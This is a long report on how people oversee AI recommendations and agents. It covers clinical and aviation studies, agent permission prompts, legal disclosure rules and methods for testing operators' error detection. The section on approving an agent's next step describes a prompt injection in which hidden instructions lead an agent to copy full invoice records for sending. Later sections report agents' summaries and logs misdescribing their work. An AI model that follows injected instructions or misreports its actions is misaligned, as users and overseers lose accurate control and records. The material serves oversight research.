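A nurse may have learned in training that a sepsis score is unreliable until the first blood count is back. Whether she uses that knowledge depends on when the alert reaches her, how many other alerts she has had that shift, and whether she has already formed an opinion about the patient.

### Before or after the recommendation

Most systems show their recommendation first, so the operator tends to look for reasons to accept or reject it instead of working from the facts to her own answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls this backward reasoning. It can save time when the recommendation is right, but the operator may never think of a fact that the system left out.

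One remedy is to make the operator commit to an answer before seeing the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with a version that made people wait for the advice. Such designs, called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance, but people disliked using them. A hospital that let its staff choose the most pleasant screen could therefore reject a design that helps them catch errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that the system is also less useful to people because they get no help while they work out their own answer. People may still abandon a right answer after committing to it, as the bird experts did when they saw matching photographs.

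Another arrangement gives the operator the information behind a recommendation before the recommendation. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* describes an experiment in which people made a high-stakes decision with a recommender system. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much of its information people had. Having that information improved people's performance and made them less likely to over-rely on the system. They could also pinpoint its limits and tell when to trust it. This makes sense because someone who has seen the facts a system used is more likely to notice that one is missing. But the operator and the system share the same evidence, so the operator may repeat the system's mistakes or, like the radiologists, count the evidence twice.

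A system can also help throughout an operator's work without recommending anything. Zhang and colleagues tested this with airline pilots, who routinely consider during normal flights where they would land if something went wrong.

### Pilots choosing where to land

The study had 32 professional pilots fly three scenarios in a simulator, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their runways, weather and distance. Each pilot used one of four versions:

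- The baseline version showed the list only in an emergency and had no AI.
- The recommendation version sorted the list in an emergency and marked up to three airports as the best.
- The continuous version showed the list throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, but recommended nothing.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

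In the last scenario, Hamburg airport closed after a power cut, about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. Both versions with recommendations put Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternative, but every other flight to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and Hanover was running out of room. The system had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the information in the table.

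| | Baseline | Recommendation | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the baseline and recommendation groups was statistically significant. Knowing in general what the system left out did not make most pilots in the recommendation group think of traffic. The two who did think of it had set the recommendations aside and thought through the options themselves.

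The system also influenced pilots when it gave no recommendation. The tablet highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots considered the runway safe, but several found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look more closely at Hanover.

The AI versions saved time in some situations. After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots using them decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than the baseline group, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, the combined group decided about 82 seconds sooner than the recommendation group, but the statistical support for this difference was also weak. Many in the combined group had already chosen Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without this preparation had to check it from the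 beginning.

Pilots considered fewer options under time pressure. In the medical emergency, they tended to check only the first airport on the list. After the Hamburg closure, they had time to think of others, and almost all did, but six of the eight pilots in the recommendation group still followed the flawed advice. Giving operators more time may therefore not be enough if the recommendation has already narrowed what they think about.

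Thirty of the 32 pilots said the system's greatest benefit was having a lot of information in one place, which even the baseline version provided. More than half asked exactly what its figures included, such as whether the time to an airport covered the approach, while far fewer asked how the AI worked.

*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by the study's lead author, reports that people over-rely on AI more when decisions are hard and after they have used a system repeatedly. It concludes that recommendations should come late in the decision process. One of the pilots described a similar rule, that captains should hear the first officer's view before giving their own.

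These experiments used different tasks, so the last column of the table below is a judgement rather than a measured result.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | Can draw attention to a case the operator would have missed | She may consider only what the system considered | Alerts that have to interrupt, such as those for sepsis |
| Own judgement first | An independent opinion to compare with the system's | Extra time, no help while thinking, and unhappy users | Planned work, such as reading X-rays |
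| Context first | A better sense of what the system lacks | Reading time, and a risk of sharing the system's mistakes | Decisions with few inputs |
| Continuous support | A plan ready before an emergency | Attention during quiet periods, and bias from highlights | Long periods of watching, as in a cockpit |

### Repeated alerts and the cost of saying no

If 13 in every 100 sepsis alerts are right and a nurse spends three minutes on each alert, she works for about 23 minutes for every correct one. She may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. When nearly all the requests a person reviews are safe, repetition teaches them to approve instead.

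AI agents produce many requests for approval. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and many agents ask for permission before a step that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

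An experiment in the same article is more informative. For each of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, these figures compare different people, and those who had got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had none of their own work at risk.

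Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product and does not say how often the check blocks safe commands, but the difference between the check and the testers is still large enough to matter. The company has since made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams.

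People seem to pay more attention when there is more to think about. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some participants skipped reviews under time pressure, much as officials say happened with target confirmations before the Minab strike.

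Rejecting a recommendation can also take more effort than accepting it. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one would each do 1,000 units of harm. A doctor should then reject a recommendation if she thinks it more likely wrong than right. If rejecting it also requires forms and phone calls, and that burden is equivalent to 200 units of harm, accepting is the better choice unless the chance of error exceeds 60 per cent. A hospital has good reasons to record why doctors reject advice, but it could let them click a reason from a short list, and sometimes ask why they accepted advice too. Rejecting a recommendation may also be socially uncomfortable if the doctor has to justify her decision to a supervisor, as air traffic controllers do.

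### When checking AI is the job

Some people check AI output as a regular duty, separately from its use. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. The tutors read anonymised conversations and, for at least five a week, wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

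The tutors had plenty of freedom and could manage the workload. But they found the work repetitive, could not see whether it made any difference, and felt cut off from the students. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". After two months, the researchers changed the interface, and the tutors used the new version for about three weeks.

A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more varied. A page for sharing and discussing conversations gave them what one tutor called "a sense of community". They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once using that feedback. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors then reported a greater sense of mastery.

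The new interface did not resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their work mattered. They wanted to see the assistant keep changing in response to their comments, which would have required the course staff to keep updating it. They also had no agreed standard for a good answer, and one tutor noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour in opposite ways in different conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or reveal disagreements about it, but somebody responsible for the system has to decide what the standard is. Until they do, nobody can calculate an error detection rate, because reviewers disagree about what counts as an error.

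The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. The popular filter could make the checks less thorough if tutors used it to choose only the interesting conversations. Adding a few random conversations to each tutor's selection would reduce that risk.

### Approving an agent's next step

A request for permission usually describes only the next action, and the danger may lie in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

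The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge requests like this on one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, plus a sentence above the buttons that connected them, for example by tracing the attachment to raw invoice records. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

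| | Description | Exact details | Instructions and log | Same facts, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests rejected | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Safe requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| d′ (calculated from the rows above) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Median time per decision | 16 s | 23 s | 39 s | 33 s |

The extra information made people more cautious, but the rise in d′ suggests that they also became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The improvement between the last two screens could have been due to chance. Decisions took twice as long on the connected screen as on the simplest one, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests a day. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so people had more reason to stay alert than they would in ordinary work.

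Even without an attacker, a short request can hide what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the request was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

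Rules made in advance could reduce the number of requests, if people were willing to rely on them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

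People who set rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent for those asked to approve each action and 54 per cent for the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they personally approved 133. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

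### Reviewing finished work

Many agents run from start to finish, leaving the user to inspect only the result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). But the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) set limits beforehand, worked on the plan with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also used shortcuts, such as taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

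Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how that shortcut can fail. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results.

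| How far participants got | Number of defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

A general check and direct reading of the code revealed the other two defects. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

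Most people therefore did check, but many checked the wrong thing and didn't realise they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when they had one correct result in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. Participants did better in the second half of the session, after learning how their earlier solutions had turned out, though practice may also have helped.

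### The agent's account of its own work

The summary an agent writes when it finishes is the quickest thing to review. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with automatic logs from a collection of 5,851 real programming sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. At that rate, the summary of an average session, which had about 65 actions, would mention about six. Given only the summary, a language model could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

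Summaries are meant to leave some things out, and nobody needs a list of every file an agent opened. But summaries were no more complete in sessions that later needed correction than in other sessions, so developers could not use the amount of detail as a warning sign. The further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who had approved the plan could then be reassured by a summary that misdescribed how the agent had done the work.

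A summary can also repeat the mistake it should reveal. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may report that a customer's wrong total is correct. Asking another AI model to check the report may not help much. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small 2025 model to check agents' claims against the logs, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person judged unsupported. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often the summaries were false.

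*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that logged adding three items to an online food order when the basket contained only two. The participant believed the log. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

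### What to show instead

A reviewer needs information that she can compare with the agent's account. Ideally, separate software records the agent's actions, so that the record does not depend on what the agent writes.

| Information | What it lets the reviewer find out | How to present it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | What the agent changed, sent, bought or deleted | An automatic record with the most consequential actions first |
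| Sources used | Whether the evidence supports the result, and what the agent failed to find | Links to exact passages, and a list of unsuccessful searches |
| Departures from the request | Where the agent made an assumption or did something extra | The original request beside the assumptions and extra actions |
| Test results | Which requirements somebody has checked | A list of requirements, with the untested ones marked |
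| What she can undo | Which decisions cannot wait until the end | A warning before the action, and an undo button afterwards where possible |

The last row could greatly reduce interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can reverse an action. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3 per cent of actions matched their list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If an agent asked for permission only before those, a developer would see about one request every five sessions. Asking before every irreversible action would produce more requests, because the list omitted some, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

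### Whether oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. Operators have to follow long streams of activity and approve one request after another, which tires them. Over time, they also get less practice at the work itself and lose the skills they need to notice mistakes.

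Mitchell and her co-authors also describe how training could make this worse. If tired users approve confident, simple summaries, and a developer treats their approval as a sign of success, the next version of the agent may learn to produce more summaries like these.

They recommend changes to both agents and workplaces. Developers could have agents ask users for their own view first, group related actions into one review, and let software handle checks that need no human judgement. Employers could limit shift lengths, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to test whether workers catch them. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval.

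The paper answers three objections. Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that these help but still depend on users' attention, which declines over long sessions. A third group believes that well-aligned agents will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and add that training on users' preferences cannot be relied on to produce such agents if users prefer answers that make them less careful.

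The evidence is stronger for short-term lapses than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to relax after a single correct result. For long-term effects, the paper relies partly on people's own reports and on early research on brain activity during essay writing. The paper also does not test its remedies together, so an employer would have to find out which ones work in its own office.

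Anthropic's results support handing routine approvals to software, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. People would then handle fewer but harder cases, with less everyday practice for dealing with them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. A company that automates routine approvals could have its programmers spend some of the saved time writing and testing code without the agent.

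## Meeting legal requirements on what operators are told

An employer can change shifts and approval screens itself, but it needs the supplier to tell it what data a model learned from and where the model fails. In 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals about the decision-making software they buy. According to a California Department of Justice letter (2026), many replied that important details were often proprietary and that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased. American and European laws give suppliers some reasons to disclose more.

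### The American exemption for advice a doctor can review

The FDA regulates much diagnostic and treatment software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. Under the last condition, known as Criterion 4, it must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

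FDA guidance says that, to meet the legal requirement, a developer should state the intended users and patients in the software or its labelling, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works. The developer should also describe the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies, so that the doctor can judge whether they apply to her patients. Katten's *FDA clinical decision support software guidance refresh*, a law firm's summary, adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as a missing blood test.

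The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) says critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions the law did not contain. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions.

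| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software offers only one recommendation | Regulated as a device | Fails the test, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Software gives a risk score for a disease | Regulated as a device | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some scores |
| Description of the method | Detailed enough that developers found it hard to protect trade secrets | A summary of the general approach, suited to the user |
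| Amount of information | A long list of recommended disclosures | Largely the same list, with the most relevant information first and more detail available |

A shorter display is more likely to be useful on a busy ward. But the developer chooses which information comes first, and has little commercial reason to start by saying which patients the tool works badly for.

The guidance describes a risk score that a developer could sell without the FDA's permission. It predicts future heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicted events in the next 24 hours, the developer would need permission. To decide whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, the agency considers how automated the software is and how quickly she must act. This fits the checking rule, because evidence helps a doctor little if she has no time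 to check it. It also helps explain why a sepsis flag like Bayesian Health's goes through FDA clearance.

The long-range score is harder to justify as reviewable, because a doctor can confirm all four inputs but not the forecast. The recommended validation summary could include calibration results for patients like hers, which a list of inputs and a description of the method cannot provide. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they are not properly validated.

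### The rule on model cards for hospitals

The other American rule covers software that the FDA may never examine. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified products, according to the California letter. ONC's HTI-1 rule added a requirement that, from January 2025, developers disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool in a certified product.

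Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list, which covers who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer would monitor and maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

The facts had to be in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says a developer could show them on the screen or put them behind a further click or a link. Healthcare Dive reported that the rule required access only for "a limited set of identified users". A hospital could therefore have a complete model card that its night nurses never saw.

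The duty also depended on how the tool reached the hospital. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covered any predictive tool a record company supplied as part of its certified product, even if another firm had built it. If a hospital bought the same tool separately and connected it itself, the rule did not require the record company to supply the 31 facts.

### The decision to remove the model cards

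In December 2025, about a year after the duty began, ONC proposed removing it. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC dropped much of the overhaul it had first planned. The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed. But ONC went ahead with the change to model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers no longer have to display or maintain the listed facts, or meet the rule's risk-management requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

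ONC argued mainly that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. It said in its proposal that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, and no published research showing that the cards helped organisations evaluate AI. ONC also said that the rule was unfair to record companies, because other technology firms selling similar AI had no such duty, and that removing the rule would encourage innovation. Developers had told ONC (2025) that part of the wider decision-support requirement was costly and of "questionable value". That part required them to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard data set, including a patient's type of phone number.

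The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes to certification without mentioning the cards specifically.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A safety committee could use a card to question a vendor before buying a tool, and later compare the promised performance with the actual results. The California Department of Justice made a similar case, and said that if cards were hard to understand, ONC should improve them. It also pointed out that hospitals have a legal duty to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race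 or age. That will be harder if vendors do not tell them what a tool uses.

Neither side had good evidence about how much the cards were used. ONC treated a lack of published evidence as a reason to remove them, although they had been compulsory for only a year and the rule did not require anyone to record how many people read them. California cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important, but people can consider a document important and never open it. ONC could have asked developers to record how often hospital staff opened the cards, and asked safety committees whether a card had ever changed a purchasing decision.

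The argument about clinicians is probably right, but it is not a strong reason to stop informing the people who decide whether clinicians get the tool. A purchasing committee has time to read a page of test results, and one bad purchase affects thousands of recommendations.

Nonalgorithmic argues that for many tools outside FDA review, only the federal rule against discrimination still applies. This is not quite true of exempt clinical software, which must still meet Criterion 4, although the FDA does not check this before the software is sold. It is closer to true of administrative tools. The California letter describes one that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that a clinic could book two people for the same time. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. A receptionist who saw one prediction at a time would have had little chance of noticing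 this disparity.

Hospitals can still write the 31 facts into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again after each update. A large hospital group will find this easier than a small clinic with little bargaining power. Hospitals can also keep their own records of how often staff reverse a system's output. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84 per cent, reversing about 58 per cent of the AI's non-approvals (22 ÷ 38). The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

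### What the European Union will require

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. The Act does not cover purely military systems and leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. An assistant that drafts ordinary customer replies would not usually count as high-risk, so the rules described here generally don't help a clerk who checks its drafts.

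Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy
- foreseeable uses that could endanger health, safety or basic rights
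- where appropriate, performance for particular groups and the input data the system needs
- where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output, and how to interpret that output
- the measures for human oversight, planned changes to the system, maintenance, and how to use its logs.

For a sepsis score like Epic's, the known circumstances would presumably include that it is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. But Article 13 does not specify which measure of accuracy a supplier must use, so a supplier might report an AUC of 0.82 without saying that only 13 per cent of alerts are right. A hospital could object that such instructions do not help it interpret an alert.

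The instructions go to the hospital or company, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 lists what the system must enable those people to do, as appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column below draws on evidence about operators rather than the Act.

| Article 14 requires that overseers can | What this is likely to take |
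|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Results for their own kinds of cases, and recent figures from their workplace |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on AI too much | Practice with wrong recommendations, since general warnings have had little effect |
| Interpret the output correctly | Calibrated confidence figures, and evidence they can look up |
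| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to reject it that takes no more effort than accepting it |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop control that works before an action becomes irreversible |

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Checking separately prevents the second person from simply agreeing with the first. But if the system shows both people the same high-confidence match, they may still make the same mistake.

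These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

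The Act leaves many practical details to European standards and European Commission guidelines. A supplier that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complained in November that nobody had explained exactly how companies should provide a competent overseer or how anyone would enforce the requirement.

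### What each rule secures

| | FDA's Criterion 4 | HTI-1, before the removal | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about one recommendation | Relevant patient data, unknowns and the basis for the advice | None required by the 31 facts | Help with interpreting the output, but no duty to give reasons for every recommendation |
| Information about the system | Purpose, method, data and validation | Purpose, funding, risks, data, performance and monitoring | Purpose, accuracy, limits, risks, and sometimes results by group |
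| Main omission | Proof that the tool works at this hospital | Anything about the patient in front of the doctor | A required measure of how often recommendations are right |
| Evidence that operators can use the information | No proof required before sale | None | An assessment of oversight measures, but no set test or minimum error detection rate |

Criterion 4 depends on what the developer intends the software to let a doctor do. A developer can therefore describe a model's inputs and logic in good faith without testing whether the description helps doctors reject more wrong recommendations. The EU rule comes closer to requiring a result, because the system must allow effective oversight. Suppliers have to assess their oversight measures in the technical file, but they could do so by describing a training course and an override button. A regulator that wanted stronger evidence could ask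 for an experiment that mixes wrong recommendations with right ones and measures the share of wrong ones that operators catch.

### Regulators' doubts about the human check

The people who write and enforce such rules, including the European Data Protection Supervisor, are often sceptical of human checks. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and ONC defended its repeal by saying that clinicians had no time for the information it had required. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, considered overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

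If a bank has to compensate customers for the errors that an employee misses, it has more reason to give her enough time to check, or to automate the checks that software does better. But she still needs a way to identify which recommendation is wrong. And if the bank holds her responsible instead, she may approve whatever the system recommends and blame the system if anything goes wrong.

A law that requires a human check does not guarantee that a human does the checking. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs grading its models' answers because they had AI do the grading.

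## Testing whether operators can tell right recommendations from wrong ones

None of these laws sets a minimum error detection rate, so a hospital or office that wants to know how many errors its staff catch has to run its own trial.

### Setting up a trial

Testers first choose which failure modes to include, based on past incidents, audits and likely harm. For a sepsis system, they might choose alerts based on old blood tests, alerts for patients who have just had surgery, and sepsis patients who get no alert. Missing alerts may be the hardest of these failures to notice. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a letter T among similar shapes while simulated software drew a box around any T it detected. They did much worse when the software missed a T than when it boxed the wrong shape.

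Next, the testers need cases whose right answers they can establish without the system. For *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 216 replies in which tutors praised a student. Two experienced tutors judged whether each reply was effective praise, and a third expert settled their disagreements. If experts cannot agree on a case, the testers should leave it out, because nobody can say whether rejecting the advice was a mistake.

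The testers then plant the errors. They can use cases the system got wrong, but those cases may be unusually hard, and operators might have failed on them even without advice. Matzen and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the software's output. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own. A reasonable compromise is to copy the pattern of real errors and show each case with right advice to half the operators and with wrong advice to the other half. The explanation beside a wrong answer should be one the system would produce.

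Finally, the testers randomly assign the operators to work with the full interface, the recommendation alone, or no AI. Comparing the first two groups shows what the explanation adds. The group without AI shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway, which can be many. Chen and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge the replies with and without advice from GPT-4. The table covers only the replies that GPT-4 judged wrongly.

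| Share of these replies that people also judged wrongly | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| AI's answer only | 66% | 76% |
| AI's answer with written reasons | 75% | 80% |

Comparing the first row with the second shows that the AI's answers, given without explanations, raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points. The AI did not cause the rest of the mistakes in the second row.

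### Scoring the results

Suppose a group of doctors judges whether the patient has an infection in each of 100 cases. For each case, a doctor gives her own answer, sees the AI's, and may then change her mind.

| | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor right at first | 45 | 45 |
| AI right, doctor wrong at first | 25 | 12 |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first | 20 | 12 |
| AI wrong, doctor wrong at first | 10 | 0 |
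| Total | 100 | 69 |

The AI was wrong in 30 cases and the doctors rejected its answer in 12, so

error detection rate = 12 ÷ 30 = 40%

They also accepted 57 of its 70 right answers, or 81 per cent. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that cover only the cases where person and AI disagreed at first:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first = 12 ÷ 25 = 48%

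relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the doctor was right at first = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

These measures show more clearly how the advice changed people's minds. But unlike the error detection rate, they leave out the ten cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake, and those patients get the wrong treatment too.

*Beyond AI advice* pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong.

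Asking operators for their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation can itself reduce over-reliance. If the real system shows its recommendation first, a trial that always asks for this initial answer may make operators look more careful than they will be at work. Testers can check for this by letting some operators skip the initial answer and comparing the two groups' error detection rates.

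### Why the doctors fell short

The doctors got 69 cases right, one fewer than if they had accepted every AI answer. Guo and colleagues provide a way to find out why by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who makes the best use of the available information.

Suppose the screen shows how old each patient's blood test is. The doctors and the AI disagreed at first in 45 cases. The test was recent in 25 of these, and the AI was right in 20 of them. The test was old in the other 20, and the AI was right in only five. An ideal reasoner would follow the AI when the test was recent and the doctor when it was old, which would give the right answer in 35 of the 45 disagreements. Adding the 45 cases that both had right from the start would give 80 correct answers.

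The doctors followed the AI in 20 disagreements, whereas the ideal reasoner would have done so in 25. If they had still followed it 20 times, but only when the blood test was recent, they could have expected 77 right answers. The shortfall of 11 therefore has two parts:

reliance loss = 80 − 77 = 3

discrimination loss = 77 − 69 = 8

Persuading the doctors to follow the AI more often would recover at most three cases, while helping them notice the age of the blood test could recover eight. If the ideal reasoner had scored only 71, neither remedy would have helped much, and the hospital would have needed to show doctors better information.

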